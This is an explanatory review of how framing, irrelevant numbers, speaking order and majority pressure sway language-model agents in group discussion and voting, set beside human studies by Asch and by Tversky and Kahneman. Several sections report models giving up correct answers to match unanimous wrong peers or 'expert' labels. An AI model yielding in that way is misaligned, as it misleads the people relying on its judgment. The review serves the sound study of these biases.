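# How framing, early opinions and group pressure sway language models in group discussion

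## What the studies measure, and the human findings they start from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often work in groups. Several models may discuss a question and vote on it, grade another system's output as a panel of judges, or agree on a plan and each carry out part of it. A model in such a group is called an agent, and the participants whose answers it reads are its peers. Researchers want to know how much an agent's answer depends on things that have little to do with the merits of the question, such as its wording, which number or opinion came first, how important a speaker sounds, and how many peers agree. They have borrowed most of their study designs and nearly all of their vocabulary from experiments on people.

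In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to name the oldest college in Cambridge. Alone, it correctly answered Peterhouse. When asked in a group conversation where every earlier participant had named King's College, it answered King's too. If six peers backed King's and the group then voted, King's would win whatever the model answered, and the model's switch would only remove the one sign of disagreement. If the six were evenly split between the two colleges, the same switch would decide the vote.

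There were no other participants in that conversation. The experimenters had written the peers' lines into the prompt, the text a model reads before it replies. The prompt in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) simply lists answers from "Participant 1: C" to "Participant 7: C" and ends with a line giving the model its turn. Software pastes a live peer's message into the prompt too, so in both cases the model has only words to go by. This makes the experiments cheap and exact. But a scripted peer never responds to the model or changes its answer, so experiments with live discussion are a separate kind of evidence.

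In many studies, the model can still see its first answer when it answers again. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question, reads six short messages such as "Mary: I go with (B)" or "Jack (team leader): I choose (C)", and answers again with its earlier reply still in the conversation. When all six peers backed the same wrong option, four small models abandoned 62.9% of their initially correct answers. When the peers disagreed and three of them gave the correct answer, the models abandoned 15.6%.

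### Numbers and wordings

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a value seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped at, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

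The starting value can come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Students who read 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who read the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from the partial result.

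Framing is the effect of wording on a choice when the facts stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that 600 would, and 78% took the gamble. Both groups had the same options, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk over gains and accept it over losses.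 The wording of a question may therefore sway a group's answer before anybody speaks.

### Majorities, allies and authority

Nearly every study of conformity in language models builds on the experiments of Solomon Asch, who first reported results in 1951. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), a student sat in a group of seven to nine people who each said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All the others were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, they all named the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by at least three quarters of an inch. The student answered next to last, after hearing all but one of them.

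The task was easy. In a control group of 37 students who judged alone, fewer than 1% of answers on those 12 trials were wrong. Among the 123 students who faced a majority, 36.8% were wrong, though Asch stressed that most answers were still correct. These students varied widely. About a quarter never erred, and a similar share erred on eight or more of the twelve trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gives about 32% for the 1951 experiment, so both 32% and 36.8% are used as the human baseline.

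Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, tested the size of a majority separately from its unanimity. Students erred on 3.6% of trials against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and the rate against fifteen was 31.2%. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. Students with one ally who gave the correct answer erred only a fourth as often as they did against a united majority. If the ally joined the majority after six trials, errors rose back to about the level seen with a united majority. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter was wrong and picked a line still further off than the majority's.

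Authority is a different source of influence. Asch's article also describes older studies in which people shifted their judgments towards the views of experts who gave no arguments. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram found that 65% of participants followed an experimenter's orders to give shocks up to what they believed was 450 volts. In studies of models, authority is only a cue in the text, such as a title, credential, role label or tone, that suggests the speaker should be believed. The words "team leader" after Jack's name are one example.

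### Two reasons for going along

In Asch's interviews, some of the students who had yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, while others said they had gone along so as not to spoil the results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these motives the names that researchers still use. Informational influence is following others because their answers are evidence about the world. Normative influence is following them to meet their expectations, and so avoid conflict or win acceptance.

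They tested the distinction by varying the conditions of Asch's line-judging task. Each student judged one series with the lines in view and one from memory, and had 24 chances across the two series to follow a majority of three that was wrong.

- Face to face with the others, students made 7.08 such errors on average.
- Behind partitions, answering with a button, they made 5.92.
- Behind the same partitions, but with theatre tickets promised to the groups that made the fewest errors, they made 12.47.

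Errors doubled even though the reward was for accuracy. About half of the students in that condition said, unprompted, that they felt obligated to the group. Students behind partitions still averaged 5.92 errors, while people who judge such lines alone make almost none. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students were also treating the others' answers as information. Each of these conditions had only 13 to 15 students, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their exact size.

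Deutsch and Gerard added that a measuring or computing machine could exert informational influence on a person's judgment, but hardly normative influence. Research on agents tests whether normative influence can act on a machine. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a test close to the original. One version of the prompt states that peers will see who cast which vote, another states that the vote is anonymous, and the difference between the model's responses to the two measures the normative part. Further versions state that the same members will, or will not, go on working together. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) treats a switch to an answer that the model never gave when it worked alone as a sign of something closer to normative influence. This is weaker evidence, because a new answer from peers can also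 act as information. In both tests, "normative" describes a pattern of response to certain sentences and does not require that the model want to be liked.

### Three things called anchoring

Writers on group discussion use "anchoring" for at least three effects. Suppose four agents are estimating the cost of repairing a bridge, and their instructions mention the budget of an unrelated project. If their estimates move towards that figure, this is anchoring in the sense of the wheel-of-fortune experiment, and the test is to change only the figure. If the group's final estimate depends on which agent spoke first, this is a first-speaker effect, and the test is to shuffle the speaking order. If an agent that said 3 million in the first round still says 3 million in the last, whatever the others have argued, this is opening-position persistence, and the test is to compare agents that had to state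 a position at the start with agents that did not.

The effects can work against each other, because persistence makes an agent resist its peers, while a strong first-speaker effect requires later speakers to give way. They can also add up when the first speaker persists and the others yield. So if a group ends up at its first speaker's initial opinion, that alone is little evidence of how readily its members yield.

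People can show strong persistence too. Deutsch and Gerard had some students write down their own judgment before they learned what the others had chosen. Students behind partitions averaged 5.92 errors when they wrote nothing down first, and 3.90 when they wrote on a pad that was wiped clean after each trial. They averaged 1.37 when they wrote on paper, even though they did not sign it and knew that nobody would collect it.

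The design of a study of models may matter for the same reason. Qu and colleagues leave the model's first answer in the conversation. Zhu and colleagues ask the model the question once alone and once among peers, in separate prompts, so its earlier answer is absent when it faces pressure. Results from two such studies may differ because of this design choice rather than because of the models.

### Counting changes of answer

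The simplest measure is the flip, which is any change of answer between two rounds, whatever its cause. A flip can be from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another.

The conformity rate is narrower. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, define it over the questions that a model answers correctly alone:

$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{questions right alone and wrong under pressure}}{\text{questions right alone}}$$

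If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone, but gets 20 of those 80 wrong after its peers give a wrong answer, its conformity rate is 20/80, or 25%. The calculation excludes the 20 questions it missed at the start, because it had no correct answer to change.

Other measures give different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose 14 of the 20 lost answers changed to the option the peers had named and 6 to some other wrong option. Suppose also that, of the 20 questions missed at the start, 3 were corrected and 7 changed from one wrong answer to another.

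| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (20 + 3 + 7) / 100 | 30% |
| Conformity rate | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Share of correct answers lost to the peers' option | 14 / 80 | 17.5% |
| Fall in accuracy | from 80 to 63 correct | 17 points |

All four kinds of figure appear in the literature. Qu and colleagues call the flip rate a "revision rate", and their "harmful revision rate" has the same form as the conformity rate. Zhu and colleagues use "conformity level" for the third row's figure on factual questions, and they found that models under pressure often switched to wrong answers that no peer had given. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Weng and colleagues report a conformity rate of 24.4% under wrong guidance but an accuracy change of only 14.9 points.

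They also apply their formula to a set-up where the peers are wrong in the early rounds and right in the last one. An agent that changes a correct answer to a wrong one there has moved away from its peers' latest answer. They still call the result the "conformity rate", although "distrust" would describe it better.

Pressure can shift an agent's stated belief without changing its answer. Before a model writes an answer letter, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, compare the probabilities of the answer letters before and after the pressure. If the wrong option rises from 0.10 to 0.35 while the right one stays ahead, the answer is unchanged but the stated belief has shifted by 0.25. An easier method is to ask the model how confident it is. Qu and colleagues do this on a scale from 1 to 10, but treat the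 reply as a supplement because it is not guaranteed to track accuracy.

The last measure relies on asking the same question afresh many times, which Asch could not do because people remember their earlier answers. A model can be asked in a new conversation each time, and its answers often vary because the software usually picks words partly at random. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* samples a model many times alone and many times after it has read the other participants' answers, then compares the two distributions. If an answer appears in 2 of 50 trials alone and 30 of 50 after the model has read its peers' answers, those answers clearly influenced it. A single trial of each kind could show no change, or a change due only to chance.

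### Why a study has to ask again without the peers

Models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again, and the request may suggest to them that the first answer was wrong. Hu and Qu measured this in six small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; the leading systems are far larger). Each model always gave its most probable answer, so answers didn't vary by chance. When the models were told to double-check and give a final answer, with no peers and no new information, 10.3% of correct answers became wrong. Six neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully, raised that to 19.7%.

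In the 100-question example, suppose a plain second request turns 8 of the 80 correct answers wrong, or 10%. The peers' messages then account for 15 percentage points of the 25% conformity rate. Without this control, the peers' effect would appear to be 25 points.

A good control can also keep the peers' messages but remove their agreement on an answer. In Qu and colleagues' study, models still changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. Zhu and colleagues gave each peer a randomly chosen answer, so there was no majority to follow. Adding participants then made little difference to accuracy in the model they tested, so the loss of accuracy in their experiment came from the peers' unanimous answer rather than the conversation around it.

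Hu and Qu removed the peers and showed models only the peers' answer, as six unattributed lines reading "The answer is B". The models then changed 66.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%, and presenting the speakers as a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the models lost only 15.2% of their correct answers, so they were not just reacting to any interruption.

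"Conformity" should mean moving to the peers' answer because the peers gave it. The word fits these results poorly, since most of the movement occurs without a peer, at least in small models. The models may still be using evidence from others, because Hu and Qu's control removes the speaker but keeps the claim, and they grant that an unsigned statement can still work as information. The result is mainly a reason not to treat a raw flip rate as a measure of response to social pressure.

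### When following the majority is right

Discussion helps when an agent drops a wrong answer after its peers give the correct one. Weng and colleagues therefore compute a separate rate for correct guidance, which is the share of questions the agent missed alone that it gets right after its peers answer correctly. They remark that this kind of conformity could be beneficial. Qu and colleagues call the same change a beneficial revision. When all six peers in their experiment were right, agents made this change on 51.5% of the questions they had first answered wrongly, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided. How much an agent should trust its peers depends on how reliable and how independent they are.

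The two rates need to be read together, because a model that rarely gives up correct answers may also rarely correct its mistakes. Of the four models that Qu and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-9B, from Google, lost the smallest share of its correct answers to a unanimous wrong group (18.4%), but it corrected only 5.0% of its mistakes when the group was unanimously right. It mostly kept its opening answer in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly adopted the group's answer, whether right or wrong. It lost 95.5% of its correct answers to wrong peers and corrected 98.2% of its mistakes with right ones.

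## Theory: when following others is rational, and why speaking order matters

An agent that answers a question and then reads a peer's answer has gained evidence, unless the peer is merely guessing. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the agent should change its mind. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, and a peer who chooses B:

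$$\text{new odds of B} = \text{old odds of B} \times \frac{P(\text{peer chooses B, if B is correct})}{P(\text{peer chooses B, if A is correct})}$$

Suppose the agent and its peers are each right 70% of the time, and the agent has chosen A. It should put the odds of B at 3 to 7. A peer who chooses B multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, which makes them even. A second such peer raises the probability of B to 70%, and six in total raise it to 98.6%. If the six peers were each right only 55% of the time, the probability of B would be just 59%.

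Agreement can be stronger evidence when a question has more than two options. If there are four options and errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones, a peer that is right 70% of the time picks any given wrong option only 10% of the time. Its answer then multiplies the odds of the option it picks, against any other option, by 7. If nearly all errors fall on one tempting wrong option, the factor drops towards 7/3, as with two options.

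In experiments with scripted peers, the model cannot tell from the prompt that the experimenter wrote the peers' answers, so it may be responding sensibly to the evidence when it switches to a unanimous wrong answer. That depends partly on whether the answers of six peers count as six separate pieces of evidence.

### When peers share their mistakes

Multiplying the odds once per peer is correct only if the peers' errors are independent. If a second peer is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, it will agree whether the first is right or wrong. The fraction in Bayes' rule for the second peer is then 1, so its answer doesn't change the odds.

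Most cases lie between full independence and exact copying. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts a number of correlated peers, $n$, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two peers. Ten peers count as ten independent peers when $\rho = 0$ and as one when $\rho = 1$. The effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many peers join.

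*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough estimates of quantities, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.906. At that correlation, ten copies are worth 1.09 independent estimators, and thirty are worth 1.10. The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, so for votes it is a guide to how much weight agreement deserves, not an exact Bayesian factor.

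The copies in that study varied independently of one another. Averaging removes this variation but leaves the model's typical answer, including its typical error. Voting works the same way. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), correlations between samples of one model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97. As the number of samples grows, the winning answer becomes more likely to be the one the model gives most often. Extra votes therefore help when that answer is correct, even if the model gives it less than half the time, but make the error more likely to win when it is wrong.

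When an agent's peers are copies of itself, their agreement gives it little new information. If they all disagree, that mainly shows that its own answer was unusual for that model.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

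Forecasting errors can overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors with each other. So as models improve, each peer's answer deserves more weight, but a second peer's agreement may add less evidence.

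Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two influences for a pair of models that both accept a false claim:

$$P(\text{both accept it}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The terms $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 10%, two independent models both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With the same 10% rates, those correlations raise the 1% to 4.2% within families and 3.3% across them. Choosing a partner from another family made little consistent difference to how often both were wrong, because the partner's own error rate mattered too.

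### How a group locks onto an early answer

Agents that start with separate evidence can still lose their independence by watching one another choose. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first.

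The second person sees the first choose A but has a tip for B. The two tips cancel, so the second person chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. The third person learns nothing from this, because the second would have chosen A with either tip. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and also chooses A, as does everyone after them. All 100 people eat at A, even though their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

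Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a run of choices, called a cascade, ends in error. In the simplest version, two answers start out equally likely. Each agent receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Suppose also that an agent follows its own signal when the evidence is balanced, as Banerjee assumes in his main model.

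1. The first agent chooses the answer that its signal favours.
2. The second agent does the same. If its signal conflicts with the first choice, the evidence is balanced and its own signal breaks the tie.
3. If the first two choices agree, the third agent knows that two signals favour that answer. A contrary signal of its own would cancel only one of them, so it follows the first two whatever its signal.
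4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have made that choice in any case. It too has only the first two signals to set against its own, so it follows, and so does every later agent.
5. If the first two choices differ, they cancel, and the third agent is in the position of the first.

The first two signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they conflict and the process starts again. The group therefore locks onto the wrong answer with probability

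$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%$$

An agent that relied on its own signal would err 30% of the time, so each agent is right to follow the earlier choices. But the group decides less accurately than it could, because it never uses the later signals. If eleven agents voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 7.8% of the time. With five such voters, it would be wrong 16.3% of the time, so a thousand agents choosing in turn do barely better than five who vote independently.

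The rule for ties makes a large difference. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, an undecided agent flips a coin, which makes the chance of a wrong cascade 24.7%. Because of the coin flip, the second agent sometimes joins the first against its own signal, and the third can't distinguish this from real agreement. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the later literature, shows that a second agent who slightly overrates its own signal improves the decisions of those who come after it.

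Letting the most expert member speak first can make a group less accurate. If the first agent's signal is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second agent should follow it even when its own signal points the other way. The whole group then relies on one signal and errs almost 30% of the time. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted from least to most senior, and some US Navy courts still do.

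Cascades of this kind form only when agents see one another's choices without the evidence behind them, and when those choices are coarse. If agents could see every earlier signal, a long sequence would almost certainly settle on the right answer. If they reported exact probabilities, they would usually reveal their signals. A panel of judges that sees only earlier votes is close to the simple case, while agents that exchange arguments are further from it. Cascades also break easily, because one new piece of public evidence, no stronger than a single private signal, can make the next agent use its own signal again.

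In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) proved that a sequence of language-model agents ends in a cascade. In their design, a language model turns a text into a simple observation and a separate program applies Bayes' rule to it, so the theorem applies to agents that are built to update correctly. Experiments with large populations address whether ordinary chat models in a sequence also behave this way.

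### Averaging opinions

Many discussions involve graded opinions, such as a probability or a cost, and repeated rounds. The standard starting point for these is the DeGroot model, in which each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$'s opinion. Each agent's weights, including the one on its own opinion, add up to 1. If three agents start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and weight everyone equally, they all hold 0.5 after one round. With unequal weights they usually still reach a consensus, but it is closer to the opinions of the agents that others weight most heavily.

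DeGroot agents forget where they started. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a constant pull back to the opening opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\, x_i(0)$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how open an agent is to influence. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the weights are equal, the three agents settle at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 and never agree. This is how the formula represents opening-position persistence. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to DeGroot's, and at $\lambda = 0$ no agent changes its opinion.

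Neither formula represents speaking order, because all agents update at the same time. A model of speaking order has to let opinions change after each speaker.

### Why the first speaker counts for more

In a hypothetical group, Anna, Ben and Carla start with opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They speak in that order. Each states their current opinion, and both listeners move 30% of the way towards it.

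| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After Anna speaks | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| After Ben speaks | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| After Carla speaks | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

If Carla speaks first and Anna last, the mean opinion ends at 0.55. A group that approves a plan when its mean exceeds 0.5 would approve it in this order and reject it in the other. Further rounds in the same order widen the gap, and the group reaches a consensus of 0.43 or 0.57, depending on the order.

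The order matters because only Anna states her opening opinion. By the time Ben speaks he has already moved towards her, so his statement of 0.41 repeats part of hers. Carla, who started at 0.8, never gets to say so. If $n$ members each move a share $s$ of the way to every speaker and the rounds continue until they agree, the opening opinion of the $i$-th speaker has this weight in the consensus:

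$$\frac{s(1-s)^{i-1}}{1-(1-s)^n}$$

Speaking order matters more the further members move toward each speaker's opinion. If three members move halfway each time, the first speaker has a weight of 4/7, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7. With the same halfway moves, the first speaker's weight stays above one half even in a group of a hundred. If ten members move only 10% of the way, the first speaker has a weight of 15% and the last 6%, compared with 10% each under equal influence.

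Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, proved that a group always reaches a consensus if its members regard each other as equally reliable and therefore move their opinions halfway toward each speaker's. They also proved that each speaker has more weight in that consensus than any later one. Both results still hold if members give their own opinions slightly more weight than the speaker's.

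Hartmann and Rafiee Rad simulated groups whose members differ in reliability. Each member rates the others' reliability as high, medium or low, with an error that shrinks over the rounds. Members ignore a speaker they rate two levels below themselves, adopt the opinion of one they rate two levels above, and otherwise take a weighted average. The simulations counted how often the final value lay closest to the first speaker's opening value. A highly reliable member had much more influence when speaking first than in the middle or at the end. The effect also appeared when the first speaker had a reliability of 0.6 and everyone else 0.9, although less reliable first speakers generally had less influence.

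In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy simulated groups of 3 to 99 members to test whether speaking first matters more than being influential. Members started with random rankings of three options. Each time a member announced their ranking, the others moved to a ranking between their own and the speaker's, and closer to the speaker's if the speaker had a high weight. All members agreed on each speaker's weight, which the simulation drew at random between 0 and 1. After up to five rounds, pairwise majority votes determined the group's ranking.

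In groups of three, the group's final ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's opening ranking as to anyone else's in 54% of runs. The same was true of the member with the highest weight in 63.6% of runs, and of members with neither advantage in 25.4%. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's figure was still 35% to 37%, compared with about 8% for members with neither advantage, while having the highest weight gave almost no advantage. In groups of 51, the second speaker's advantage over the last speaker was about half the first speaker's, and speaking order made no difference from the fifth position on.

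These results depend on how readily members yield. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues required everyone to give their own ranking at least as much weight as the speaker's, the average benefit of speaking first fell from 21.7% to 4.7% of the maximum distance between rankings. A first speaker with a weight of zero had no advantage. This fits the averaging example and supports the earlier point that a first-speaker effect is weaker when members stick to their opening positions.

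Both papers describe the bias as one that arises among rational agents, but the agents are rational only in a limited sense, because they treat each announcement as an independent opinion. In the example, a listener who knew that Ben had moved 30% of the way from his opening opinion towards Anna's 0.2 could work out from his 0.41 that he had started at 0.5, and so avoid counting Anna's opinion twice. In the cascade, by contrast, even a perfect reasoner can't recover the signal, because others see only the choice.

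Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also leave out the content of arguments, and when they wrote, they found no established evidence of the effect in human groups. Their proofs show that speaking order can bias a group even when its members take in what they hear without error. Experiments with live discussion are needed to measure how strongly it does so among language models.

### Beliefs that leave the starting range

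In a DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen group, every new opinion is an average of existing ones, so no opinion can rise above the highest opening opinion or fall below the lowest. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that opinions in groups of language models move outside this range.

Pokharel and Dantu gave three agents running on the same language model a list of symptoms and asked each to rank the most likely of 42 diseases, with probabilities. Over five further rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. They ran ten cases three times each with Llama-3.1-70B (from Meta), Qwen3-32B (from Alibaba) and gpt-oss-20b (from OpenAI). In one Llama run, the stated probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's opening value. This probability exceeded the range of opening values by more than 0.10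 in 77% of Llama runs, against 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss.

Their explanation is that each agent has an internal belief, the hidden anchor $b_i$, which it may never state but which keeps pulling its answers:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,\bigl(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\bigr) + \beta_i\,\bigl(b_i - x_i(t)\bigr)$$

The first bracketed term is the pull of the neighbour $j$, and the second is the pull of the anchor. If $\beta_i = 0$, only the neighbour's pull remains, as in DeGroot's model. If the anchor equals the agent's opening opinion, the agent is pulled back towards that opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. The group can move outside the range of its opening opinions only if an anchor lies outside that range.

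Pokharel and Dantu fitted all three formulas to the changes between rounds. A formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better, so they also fitted each formula to two runs of a case and used it to predict the third. A score of 1 means the prediction was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than always predicting the average change.

| | DeGroot, known runs | Friedkin–Johnsen, known runs | Hidden anchor, known runs | DeGroot, new run | Friedkin–Johnsen, new run | Hidden anchor, new run |
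|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor fits known runs best for all three language models, but it predicts new runs clearly better only for Llama. For gpt-oss, it does much worse than the simpler formulas. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model and one task, and that they inferred the anchor from stated probabilities without finding it inside the model. The pull also doesn't reliably lead groups to the correct answer. Llama's groups moved the most but settled on the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

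Bayes' rule offers another explanation, which none of the three formulas includes. If two agents start at even odds and each has independent evidence that makes an answer 70% likely, the combined evidence makes it 84% likely. An agent that treats a peer's agreement as new evidence will therefore become more confident than any agent was at the start. In the Llama run that reached 0.93, the three agents began with almost the same opinion. They were copies of one language model reading the same symptoms, so most of their agreement was not new evidence. A rise of that size would be overconfidence.

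## Experiments on a single model: numbers and wordings in the prompt

The agents in a group usually read the same task description before any of them speaks. If a number or phrase in it biases them all in the same direction, a vote will not cancel the bias. Suppose each of eleven agents has a 40% chance of favouring a plan under one wording and a 60% chance under another. If they vote without seeing one another's choices, the majority approves the plan 25% of the time under the first wording and 75% under the second, so the vote widens the difference from 20 percentage points to 50.

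Experiments on a single model can measure this pull by asking the model the same question in separate conversations and changing only the number or the wording. Because answers vary from run to run, a change shows an effect only if answers to the two versions differ more than repeated answers to one version do. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using three models that advised on risky decisions. Pairs of answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was identical and 34.3% of the time when the wordings were different but equivalent.

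### Irrelevant numbers

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran a version of the wheel-of-fortune experiment on four small models. They took 100 questions with numerical answers and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs of the same length. The model then chose from nine values, ranging from the low number to the high one and including the correct answer. As the model's estimate, they used the average of the nine values, weighted by the probability it gave to each.

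| Model | Shift after low number | Shift after high number | Questions with both shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 58% |

Each shift is an average, expressed as a percentage of the range of options. For a question with options from 15 to 49 days, a shift of 20.2% is about seven days. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat model, has also been trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned Qwen model had a larger average shift than the base one, but fewer questions showed the expected pattern in both directions.

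The number of options also mattered. When the tuned Qwen model had only two values to choose from, 2% of questions showed the expected pattern. So a test with few options can miss anchoring that a finer scale would reveal.

Knowing the answer does not reliably protect a model from anchoring. Owusu and colleagues, who also traced anchoring to pathways inside the models, cite earlier behavioural work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident and wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. An agent's resistance to an irrelevant number therefore shows that it is confident in its answer, but is little evidence that the answer is right.

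### Numbers that might be evidence

Many numbers in a prompt deserve some weight, so AnchorBench, a test set that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes AnchorBench and uses a similar contrast, in which the same number comes either from a random generator or from a reliable source. A sensible agent should ignore the random number and move its estimate towards the reliable one. If its estimate moves equally far in both cases, the agent is not taking the source's reliability into account.

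SynAnchors, the test set in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), includes two procedures from psychology. In one, the model first judges whether the answer is above or below a given value and then estimates the answer, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did. In the other, an irrelevant number appears before the question. The second gives cleaner evidence of anchoring, because asking the model to compare the answer with a value can imply that the value is a reasonable guess.

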